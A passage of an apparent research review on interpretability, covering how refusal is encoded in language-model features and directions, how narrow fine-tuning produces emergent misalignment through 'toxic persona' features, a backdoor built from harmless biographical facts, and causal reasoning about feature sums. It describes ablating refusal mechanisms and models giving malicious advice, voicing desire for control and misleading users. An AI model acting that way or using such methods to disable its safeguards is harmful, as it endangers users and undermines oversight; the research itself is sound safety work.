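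In Llama, 77 of the 110 features that mattered were inactive on the prompts where they mattered, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating an inactive feature should change nothing, but leaving these features out made the ablation stop working on many prompts. The number of prompts where it changed the outcome fell from about 600 of 861 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that when the active features are removed, inactive ones become active and take over, much as the spare attention heads did in GPT-2.

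The silent features clearly affected the outcome, but it is less clear that they are a backup system for refusal in particular. In Llama, about three quarters of the silent features that became active did so on formatting tokens, and nearly all of these on the start-of-text token. Luo and colleagues note that Llama's activations on this token are abnormally large, which can disrupt an SAE.

The labels would not have led an auditor to these features. Some concerned harm and violence, but most were about programming and punctuation. The team also asked three people to judge, from the labels and the most strongly activating passages, which kinds of harm a sample of the features related to. Only 13% of their answers matched the kinds of harmful prompt on which the features were active. When the team steered Gemma with some of the dormant features and asked about meditation, the model called meditation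 a "potentially harmful practice", and at higher steering strengths it refused to discuss the subject. The same test on Llama produced no clear refusals.

In some models, refusal is less thinly spread across features. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, also found safety features that other features keep inactive, but some of the features they found had large individual effects on the prompts where they were active.

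### Several directions with nearly the same effect

More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of directions at right angles to one another in which each direction controls refusal, as does every mixture of them with positive weights. They call the set of these mixtures a cone.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three or five directions at once to test how many are needed. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked nearly as well as five. But three ways of extracting a direction gave distinct directions that were about equally effective, so the direction that works is not unique.

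This could happen if a later layer computes a refusal score by measuring how far the activation points along one fixed direction, g. If two directions are at right angles and each is 45 degrees from g, any mixture of them with positive weights is within 45 degrees of g. Steering along that mixture raises the score by at least 71% as much as steering along g. A single score would thus produce a whole cone of effective directions. A similar explanation may apply to Kazei's result, in which steering with the "as" feature produced the same opening words as steering with a probe's direction, although the two were 81 degrees apart.

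Ablation fits this model less well. If an activation points along g, removing one of the two directions halves the score, which would stop a refusal only if the score was not far above the threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that work under both ablation and addition, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They point out that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, since changing one can affect the other in later layers. Some of the directions they found are independent in this stricter sense too.

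Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The refusals differed in style. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

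At full strength, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so comparing them there could hardly show a difference. The team reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The ablation results are harder to interpret. According to the text, refusals of harmful requests collapse when the safety direction is ablated, but in a table of pooled results, ablating it changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma.

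Joad and colleagues then rebuilt each direction from the features most specific to refusals in its category. The rebuilt directions had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Some features recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. The researchers conclude that the eleven directions are different weighted sums of partly shared features. This would explain why the directions differ but have similar effects, because the shared features push the model towards refusing and the rest affect how it phrases the refusal.

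*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found a sharper division in the same model. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The directions for the two were about 75 degrees apart. Ablating the features tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the features tied to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. By another measure, though, many replies to questions about the model had only changed from outright refusals to evasions.

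Khindkar and Povarova describe the 2024-style direction as a mixture of such components, but their numbers give little support for including the component for questions about the model. The direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the component for harmful requests and 0.24 with the one for questions about the model. These two components have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, and removing that overlap reduces the 0.24 to about 0.07, as one would expect for a direction computed only from harmful and harmless requests. They also used only ten prompts per category to find the directions, so the exact angles may be unreliable.

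The refusal direction can depend on the language. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the English direction was closely aligned with the Belarusian one but almost exactly perpendicular to the Bashkir one. Bashkir had a refusal signal, but it was strongest in layers after the one the researchers had used for English.

### Is refusal a good guide to deception?

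Refusal may be unusually simple because developers train models to refuse on purpose. They show a model many harmful requests and reward much the same response to all of them, which seems likely to produce a compact mechanism. A model that deceives people because deception happened to earn a better score would not have been trained in this uniform way.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that a few directions capture refusal less well when it doesn't come from safety training. They prompted the same two models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission, and even five directions failed to control refusal reliably. However, they computed the safety directions from prompts alone and the directions for prompted refusal from prompts with replies attached, so a poorer extraction method might explain part of the failure.

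It is also unclear how much of the single direction comes from safety training. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models often refuse even before they are trained to be assistants, and that refusal directions carry over between the base and assistant versions. Training may have strengthened a direction that already existed.

A more important difference is that refusals have a recognisable beginning. In Kazei's model, nearly all refusals started with the same word, so one feature could start a refusal. Kazei searched the same SAE for a feature that marked wrong answers and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer format. The model did not recognise these answers as wrong, so they were not lies, but lies also look like ordinary answers. The SAE misses half of the variation and could easily have missed a feature for wrong answers, so the search is only weak evidence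 that none exists.

The difference of means is also harder to apply to deception than to refusal, because it needs lies that researchers can label with confidence. The resulting directions may not transfer between kinds of lie, since probes trained on some kinds often failed on others. By contrast, steering with any of Joad and colleagues' eleven directions produced refusals.

But a single direction can also affect behaviours that don't resemble refusal. Researchers have used single directions to change a model's persona, and an honesty vector had a large effect in the game with impostors. Some kinds of deception may well be as easy to steer as refusal.

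## Is a misaligned persona one feature or a blend?

A persona is a consistent character in a model's replies, such as a patient tutor or a cartoon villain. Developers train chatbots to keep the persona of a helpful assistant. In 2025 researchers found that a little training on bad examples can bring out a malicious persona. Nobody had trained these models to be malicious in general, so the effect is a good test of whether a broad harmful tendency comes from one strong feature or from many ordinary ones.

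### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests with replies that contained security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

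*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and five other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model that had no bad replies to copy, only a score for each of its own. A score carries little information, so the OpenAI team suspects that training draws on something the model already represents. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect on the team's main test.

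If a model had a single feature for a malicious character, a small increase in that feature would explain why narrow training has such broad effects. But the training might instead slightly change many ordinary features that together produce the character.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing features before and after fine-tuning, a method that researchers call model diffing. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o as it was before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot, and 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. The search had three steps:

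1. They measured each feature's average activity on the questions, both in the original GPT-4o and in nine misaligned versions of it, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and measured the misalignment at that strength.

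The table lists the ten features that steered the model most strongly, sorted by how much their activity had risen. The last column comes from a second ranking, which used the kind of examples the models had trained on instead of the 44 questions.

| Label | Rank by rise on the questions | Rank by rise on the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
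| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in web text, and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules in chats. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the one trained on insecure code, though OpenAI reports that it worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned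 one in the comparison. Activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers on the test.

Wang and colleagues also suggest why training would strengthen this feature. When they steered the original model with it, the model predicted the replies better in all the training sets of bad advice and worse in nearly all the sets of good advice. So making the model more like a toxic character is an easy way to reduce its training error on bad advice, and the character's other habits come with it.

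Most of the other nine features have harmless-sounding labels, but steering with any one of them produces misaligned answers. An auditor scanning a feature list for danger would be unlikely to stop at "first-person narrative" or "understatement", and someone who had only the training examples would not find "first-person narrative" among the top 1,000 features.

The search tested features one at a time and kept those with large effects, so it would have missed any that matter only in combination. The ten features show that strong individual causes exist, but not how much of a misaligned model's behaviour they account for.

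### Different features, different misbehaviour

The toxic persona does not seem to be the whole explanation, because misaligned models do not all misbehave the way a model steered with this feature does. Wang and colleagues scored their models on several kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

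The features also differed in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with "sarcasm and satire" did produce factual errors. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature. However, some differences between the models did correspond to which features were active. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the sarcasm features, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate "understatement". The team says its understanding of these links is limited, and for one of the comparisons it trained only one model per dataset.

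In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tool needed to find the answer. Of the features they tried, one that responds to conversations in which a character lies was the second most effective at increasing this behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona didn't increase it. So a feature for stories about liars can make a model mislead people, even though similar features didn't activate when models lied in the Secret Hitler game.

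These results fit a blend of a few features, each strong enough to matter on its own, better than they fit a single feature or a hundred features with tiny effects.

### Features that fall

Bad training also makes some features less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Ten of them were especially good at restoring normal behaviour when researchers turned them back up. Their labels include explanatory content, answers in question-and-answer text, planning advice, lifestyle advice, sad news and formal documentation.

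The feature that had fallen most, "explanatory content", was also the most effective. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas turning up any of the other nine increased incoherence. It is the most active of the 2 million features on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and it is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the instructions and on "you" in users' messages. OpenAI therefore renamed it the "assistant persona" feature.

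Turning such features down in the original model caused little misalignment, but turning up the toxic persona feature did cause it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. A list of dangerous features would leave out the protective ones, because a label like "explanatory content" doesn't sound dangerous. An auditor comparing two versions of a model would need to know which features had become less active as well as which had become more active.

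### Four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. Another language model judged between 17% and 35% of the misaligned models' answers to be misaligned.

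Most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment, and many tracked conversation structure or particular tokens. But in all four models, the features that rose included ones for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and requests to bypass the model's restrictions. The features that fell included ones for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant.

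The team picked 126 features by hand, mostly by their labels, and steered with each one alone. Only 25 of them, about 20%, caused misalignment while keeping the share of incoherent answers at or below 10%. The best feature in each model did as follows:

| Model | Label of the strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after bad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
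| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Each rate comes from 240 answers to only eight questions, so small differences, such as Llama's gap of four answers, mean little. The team also chose each feature's steering strength by its results on these same questions, which would tend to inflate the rates. To check for this, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen or fallen most. Their best rates of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2% to 5% for the features the team had picked. So lucky choices of strength can't explain the large effects, although the check left out Gemma 3, which produced the 62% result.

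These results are the best evidence against a purely distributed account of misaligned personas. In Gemma 3, one feature raised the share of misaligned answers from almost none to most. No single feature could do that much in the weak-sum model, where a hundred features each contribute a little.

Strong steering might still exaggerate what a feature does in normal use. In the weak sum, amplifying one feature to a hundred times its usual activity would add 6 to the log-odds and raise the chance of a misleading answer from 1.8% to 88%. A weak contributor would then look like a switch, so the strength of the steering matters. In the first round of tests on GPT-4o, the researchers added a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. The SAE allows 64 active features per token. If those 64 were at right angles and shared the activation equally, each would be an eighth as long as the whole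 activation, so the added vector would be roughly three times as long as an average active feature. Adding that much of one weak-sum feature would raise the chance of a misleading answer only to about 2.2%.

This estimate is rough because the toxic persona may normally be much less active than an average active feature, even in a misaligned model, which would make the steering stronger relative to its usual level. But the results with random features support the same conclusion. If every feature that rose made a small contribution, strong steering with random ones should often have caused misalignment, but it almost never did.

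A feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one that caused it in a given model. Vetter and colleagues found that turning down the strongest feature in Gemma 2 or Qwen failed to restore good behaviour in models trained on different subjects. This would be expected if several features were each enough to cause misalignment. In Gemma 2, three features produced different kinds of misalignment on the same question: fantasies of being worshipped, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Turning down a weaker feature, for "megalomaniacal declarations", brought misalignment close to 1% whatever the training subject.

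Raising features whose activation had fallen also worked well here. In Gemma 2, raising the "polite uncertainty markers" feature cut the rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. In Llama, raising a feature for the assistant's claims about its role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Other researchers set ten misalignment-related features to zero at once in versions of Llama and Qwen trained on bad medical advice, which reduced misalignment a good deal but did not eliminate it. Many of the same features had also risen, though less, in versions trained on good medical advice. The researchers suspect that the original chat model strongly suppresses such features and that any further training weakens this suppression slightly. If so, a rise in a "villain" feature is weak evidence of harm without a comparison model.

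### Which feature comes first depends on the search

In all these searches, researchers first chose features by how much their activity had changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features with the largest changes need not cause the behaviour. They sampled aligned and misaligned answers to the same questions from one misaligned model and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer. For an activation a and a feature with direction d, the estimate is

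−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where ā is the average activation over many texts and g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect the answer's improbability. The first factor is how strongly the feature could make the answer more likely, and the second is how far the feature is above its average. A feature scores highly only if it could have an effect and was active on that question.

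The 100 features that differed most on this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most. But the method still assesses one feature at a time, with the rest held fixed, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that it works poorly when an effect has levelled off. That would happen when either of two redundant features is enough to produce the effect, so a method like this could miss both.

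Of the features found, the one named "provocative" had the largest effect on two quite different problems. It increased broad misalignment by 53% in one case study, and in the other it increased a model's habit of inappropriately endorsing users' beliefs by 40%. The passages that activated it most were political arguments about topics like civic policy and governance, so an automatic label based on them would have been "political commentary". The feature got its name because steering with it produced aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric. Its effect on both problems is evidence that they have a strong shared cause. It is also evidence against treating that cause as a single "evil" concept, since the two behaviours may have over-the-top language in common.

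### Directions for whole personas

Researchers can also find personas without SAE features. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed persona vectors, which are behaviour-level directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They found each vector by subtracting average activations, as researchers do for refusal. Steering with a vector brings out its trait, and fine-tuning that changes a model's character tends to move its activations along the matching vector. They could also prevent a trait by adding its vector during fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that this cancels the pressure on the model to move in that direction.

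Soligo and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of subtraction to emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many differently trained misaligned models more aligned. Soligo's team also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

A shared direction is strong evidence that different kinds of bad training cause the same change inside a model. But it is weak evidence of how many features are involved, because the direction is a difference of averages and so, as with refusal, a weighted sum of features.

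Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training, gives a better idea of the number of features involved. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations should reflect who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas. The sets from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

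Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. So a few directions that exist before the fine-tuning are enough to produce misalignment. They also seem necessary for it to develop, but removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

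Once the misalignment had developed, removing the directions cut it by only 36%. Studies that intervene after training often leave a substantial part of the misalignment behind:

- Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen model and cut the rate from 21% to 10%. They describe the persona as partly shared between models and structured, not as a single universal axis.
- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing each version's top five with the originals cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.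 Replacing random heads had little effect, though the test used only nine questions.

A single direction or a handful of heads therefore accounts for much of the effect, and other routes account for the rest. Preventive methods have the same limitation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the researchers had identified the weights from a different subject. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks a small set of influential features during training, but misalignment re-emerges if training continues, which is consistent with it developing through other features.

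The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Training only a small add-on to the weights led to 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the activations towards the persona direction, while training all the weights led to 0.3% and moved them slightly away from it. With overtly bad medical advice, training all the weights did cause broad misalignment, and steering the model away from the persona direction during that training raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. If misalignment depended on that direction alone, the steering should have lowered the rate, so the same training must be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways.

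### An axis for the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas in general. They prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a swarm. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, so the space of personas has few dimensions compared with the thousands in an activation.

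The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end, close to the models' default persona, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster were at the other. The team defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the roles. When they steered away from the assistant end, the models were more likely to claim to be a person or to speak in a mystical style.

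Lu and colleagues tested whether this axis predicts harm by giving Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation and asking a harmful question in the second. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which account for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, so other directions must represent which character it has moved to.

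Keeping the model near the assistant end can still be useful. Lu and colleagues tried a method that leaves an activation h alone unless its strength along the axis v falls below a typical value τ, and otherwise raises it to that value:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful persona, without reducing scores on tests of ability. Like OpenAI's "assistant persona" feature, the axis helps suppress many harmful personas but doesn't identify any of them.

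### Ninety harmless facts about one man

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Each fact was harmless and not enough to identify him, so a developer who checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. A model fine-tuned on all of them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

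This experiment shows that harmless training examples can combine, but not that harmless internal features can. The most likely explanation may even be that the examples all strengthened one representation. The model had presumably read a great deal about Hitler in its original training, so each fact could be weak evidence about who it was supposed to be. If each fact were only 1.2 times as common in descriptions of Hitler as in descriptions of other people, and the facts were independent, all 90 together would multiply the odds that it was meant to be Hitler by about 13 million.

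Comparing the model's features before and after this training could show which explanation is right. If a feature for Hitler or for dictators becomes more active, and turning it down restores the normal assistant, the harmless facts produced the persona through one strong feature. If only features for things like opera and painting become more active, and the persona disappears only when researchers remove many of them together, the persona is a blend inside the model as well as in the data.

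## Is the cause the separate features or their sum?

If a malicious persona is a blend of features, we can explain the model's bad answers either by naming the persona or by listing every feature that was active at the time. Philosophers of science have long debated choices like this, mostly with simpler examples. Their work gives a fairly clear answer when the features simply add together, and it also shows how a claim about a sum can go badly wrong.

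### What counts as a cause

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X while holding Y's other causes fixed would change Y. In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), the philosopher James Woodward requires only that some intervention that changes X's value would change Y. An intervention here is an idealised experiment that affects Y only through X. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this approach to computer programs and neural networks, where researchers can carry out many such experiments.

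Interventionism's test for a cause is easy to pass, and both the separate features and their number pass it. In the weak-sum toy model, a misleading answer becomes more likely than an honest one once 67 of the hundred features are active. Suppose that the model always gives the more likely answer and that exactly 67 features are active. Switching off any one of them makes the model answer honestly, so each of the 67 is a cause. The number of active features is also a cause, since lowering it to 66 has the same result. The two explanations are compatible, because nobody can change the number of active features without changing at least one feature.

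### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) offered a way to choose between two such explanations. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. "She pecked because it was red" seems a better explanation than "she pecked because it was scarlet", since she would also have pecked at a crimson one.

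Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it is specific enough and no more specific than necessary. The target's redness is proportional to Sophie's pecking. "Brightly coloured" is too broad, because she ignores bright green targets, and scarlet is too specific, because she would still have pecked at another shade of red.

According to *Proportionality* (2021), a post on the Brains philosophy blog, Yablo goes further, holding that the scarlet explanation is false in this case. Woodward considers it true, since swapping the scarlet target for a blue one would have stopped the pecking, but less informative because it leaves out the other shades of red. For Woodward, proportionality is a matter of degree.

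Suppose that in the weak sum, 80 particular features are active and the model misleads the user. Naming those 80 as the cause is too specific, like saying "scarlet" when any red would do, because any other 80 would have had the same effect. Saying "at least 67 features were active" is like saying "red". Exactly 67 of the 100 features can be active in about 3 × 10²⁶ ways, and all of them produce the same answer, so the sum fits better as the cause.

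The right level of detail also depends on the effect. If the effect is the probability of a misleading answer, rather than which answer the model gives, "at least 67 active features" is too vague. The probability is about 50% with 67 active features and 88% with all 100, so the proportional cause is the exact number of active features.

### Why changing a total may have no single effect

The sum works as a cause here because all the features contribute equally. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what can happen otherwise. In their invented example, one kind of cholesterol (LDL) causes heart disease and another (HDL) prevents it. Researchers who don't know this measure only the total:

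| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

With the proportions of high HDL and high LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is about 48%, and among people with medium total cholesterol it is about 61%. If a doctor moves a patient to a medium total, however, the risk will become 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. Spirtes and Scheines call such a change an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of whichever mixture its treatment happened to produce.

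They then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 10% with a low total, 30% with a medium one and 80% with a high one, whatever mix of cholesterol makes up the total. The total now has a determinate effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether a total works as a cause therefore depends on the effect, and a sum of features that explains misleading answers might be useless for explaining refusals.

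*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects this problem to Yablo's. It defines a proportional cause as the coarsest variable for which each value has a determinate effect. By this definition, "scarlet" is too fine, and total cholesterol in the first example is too coarse.

Economists face the same problem. *Fiscal Aggregation and the Limits of IS--LM--BP* (2026) proves that, for small changes, total government spending can stand in for its parts only if an extra unit has the same effect on output whichever part it is added to. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that even in a randomised study, the measured effect of a total is generally a weighted average of its parts' effects, in which some weights may be negative. A total could therefore appear to lower a risk that each of its parts raises. As a remedy, *Lost in Aggregation*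 (2026) proposes stating exactly how a change in the total is spread over its parts.

### Steering can be ambiguous too

How strongly an activation points along a behaviour-level direction is also a total. Suppose that researchers find a direction r by comparing misleading replies with honest ones, and that r is an equal mixture of two features at right angles, reassurance and warmth. Suppose also that only reassurance makes the model mislead people. There are many ways to raise the activation's strength along r by 1:

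- Adding r itself adds 0.71 of each feature.
- Adding 1.41 of reassurance alone has twice the effect on misleading answers.
- Adding 1.41 of warmth alone has no effect on them.

If warmth made the model more honest, as HDL protects the heart, adding r might change nothing, even though reassurance had a strong effect.

Adding r is a well-defined experiment, but it doesn't establish that strength along r causes misleading answers. A prompt that raises this strength by making the model warmer may not have the same effect. The causal conclusion would be safe if later layers responded only to strength along r. Refusal may come close to meeting this condition in some models, since eleven directions with different mixtures of features had much the same effect.

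Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose that the same steering method works on some inputs and fails on others because the difference between two activations is ambiguous. They treat this difference as a sum of contributions from many concepts with overlapping directions, and different mixtures of concepts can produce exactly the same sum. When a steering vector deviates from the ideal direction for a given input, researchers can therefore estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help or hinder steering. Experiments on 100 concepts in several models are consistent with this explanation. However, the explanation assumes that concepts combine linearly, and steering could also be unpredictable because later layers combine them nonlinearly.

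Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that different steering vectors can have nearly the same effect. They steered two small open models towards five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, then added random directions at right angles to each steering vector. The trait scores differed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They conclude that a successful steering experiment doesn't show which direction the model itself uses.

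Many different changes with the same strength along the vector had the same effect, which mildly supports treating that strength as a cause. But random directions are an easy test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely changes any particular feature, so the result is weak evidence about replacing reassurance with warmth. In another test, two sentiment vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but led to similar scores. That could also happen if neither vector had much effect, so we need to know how far each one moved the model from its unsteered behaviour.

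Steering may also put a network in a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention do this, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Even replacing one part of an activation with a value from another real text can produce a combination that no real text would.

### Three tests for a sum

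An auditor who wants to say that a sum of features causes a behaviour can check three things:

1. **Same total, same effect.** Different mixtures with the same total should lead to the same behaviour, as in the second cholesterol example.
2. **No extra prediction.** Once the total is known, the individual features should not improve the prediction. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance.
3. **New contexts.** The relation between the total and the behaviour should hold in situations other than those that the auditor used to find it. Woodward calls this stability.

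Take two invented models with four features each: reassurance, optimism, deference and brevity. In both, the log-odds of a misleading answer are −4 with no features active and 4 with all of them active. In the even model, each feature adds 2. In the uneven model, reassurance adds 4, optimism and deference add 2 each, and brevity adds nothing. With exactly two features active, the probabilities of a misleading answer are:

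| Active features | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance and optimism | 50% | 88% |
| Reassurance and deference | 50% | 88% |
| Reassurance and brevity | 50% | 50% |
| Optimism and deference | 50% | 50% |
| Optimism and brevity | 50% | 12% |
| Deference and brevity | 50% | 12% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The number of active features passes the same-total test in the even model but fails it in the uneven one. An experimenter who activated random pairs of features and reported only the average would get 50% for both models and miss the difference.

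In the uneven model, a total that weights each feature by its contribution does pass. Reassurance alone gives a weighted total of 4, as do reassurance with brevity, optimism with deference, and optimism with both deference and brevity. The probability is 50% in all four cases.

For the prediction test, suppose that all six pairs are equally common. In the uneven model, an auditor who knows only that two features are active should predict a misleading answer 50% of the time. Learning whether reassurance is one of them should change the prediction to 75% or 25%, so the number of active features omits information that affects the prediction. But if the auditor already knows that the weighted total is 4, learning about reassurance doesn't change the prediction.

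An auditor who only observes the model might wrongly conclude that the sum of the features causes its behaviour. If the four features are always active together in ordinary text, both models mislead people 98% of the time when the features are active and 1.8% of the time when they aren't. The number of active features then predicts the behaviour as well as anything can, and even the uneven model passes the prediction test. Woodward defines conditional irrelevance by interventions rather than correlations, so the auditor has to keep the number of active features fixed, change which ones are active and check whether the behaviour changes.

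Suppose the uneven model's weights come from questions about savings. In questions about code, deference might add nothing and brevity might add 2. Optimism with deference, which totals 4 by the old weights, would then lead to a misleading answer 12% of the time instead of 50%, while reassurance alone would still do so 50% of the time. The old total would no longer predict the rate of misleading answers. In a milder case, the weights would stay the same and the baseline would drop from −4 to −6. Every mixture with a total of 4 would then give 12%, so the total would still be the right variable, but the auditor would have to measure the baseline again.

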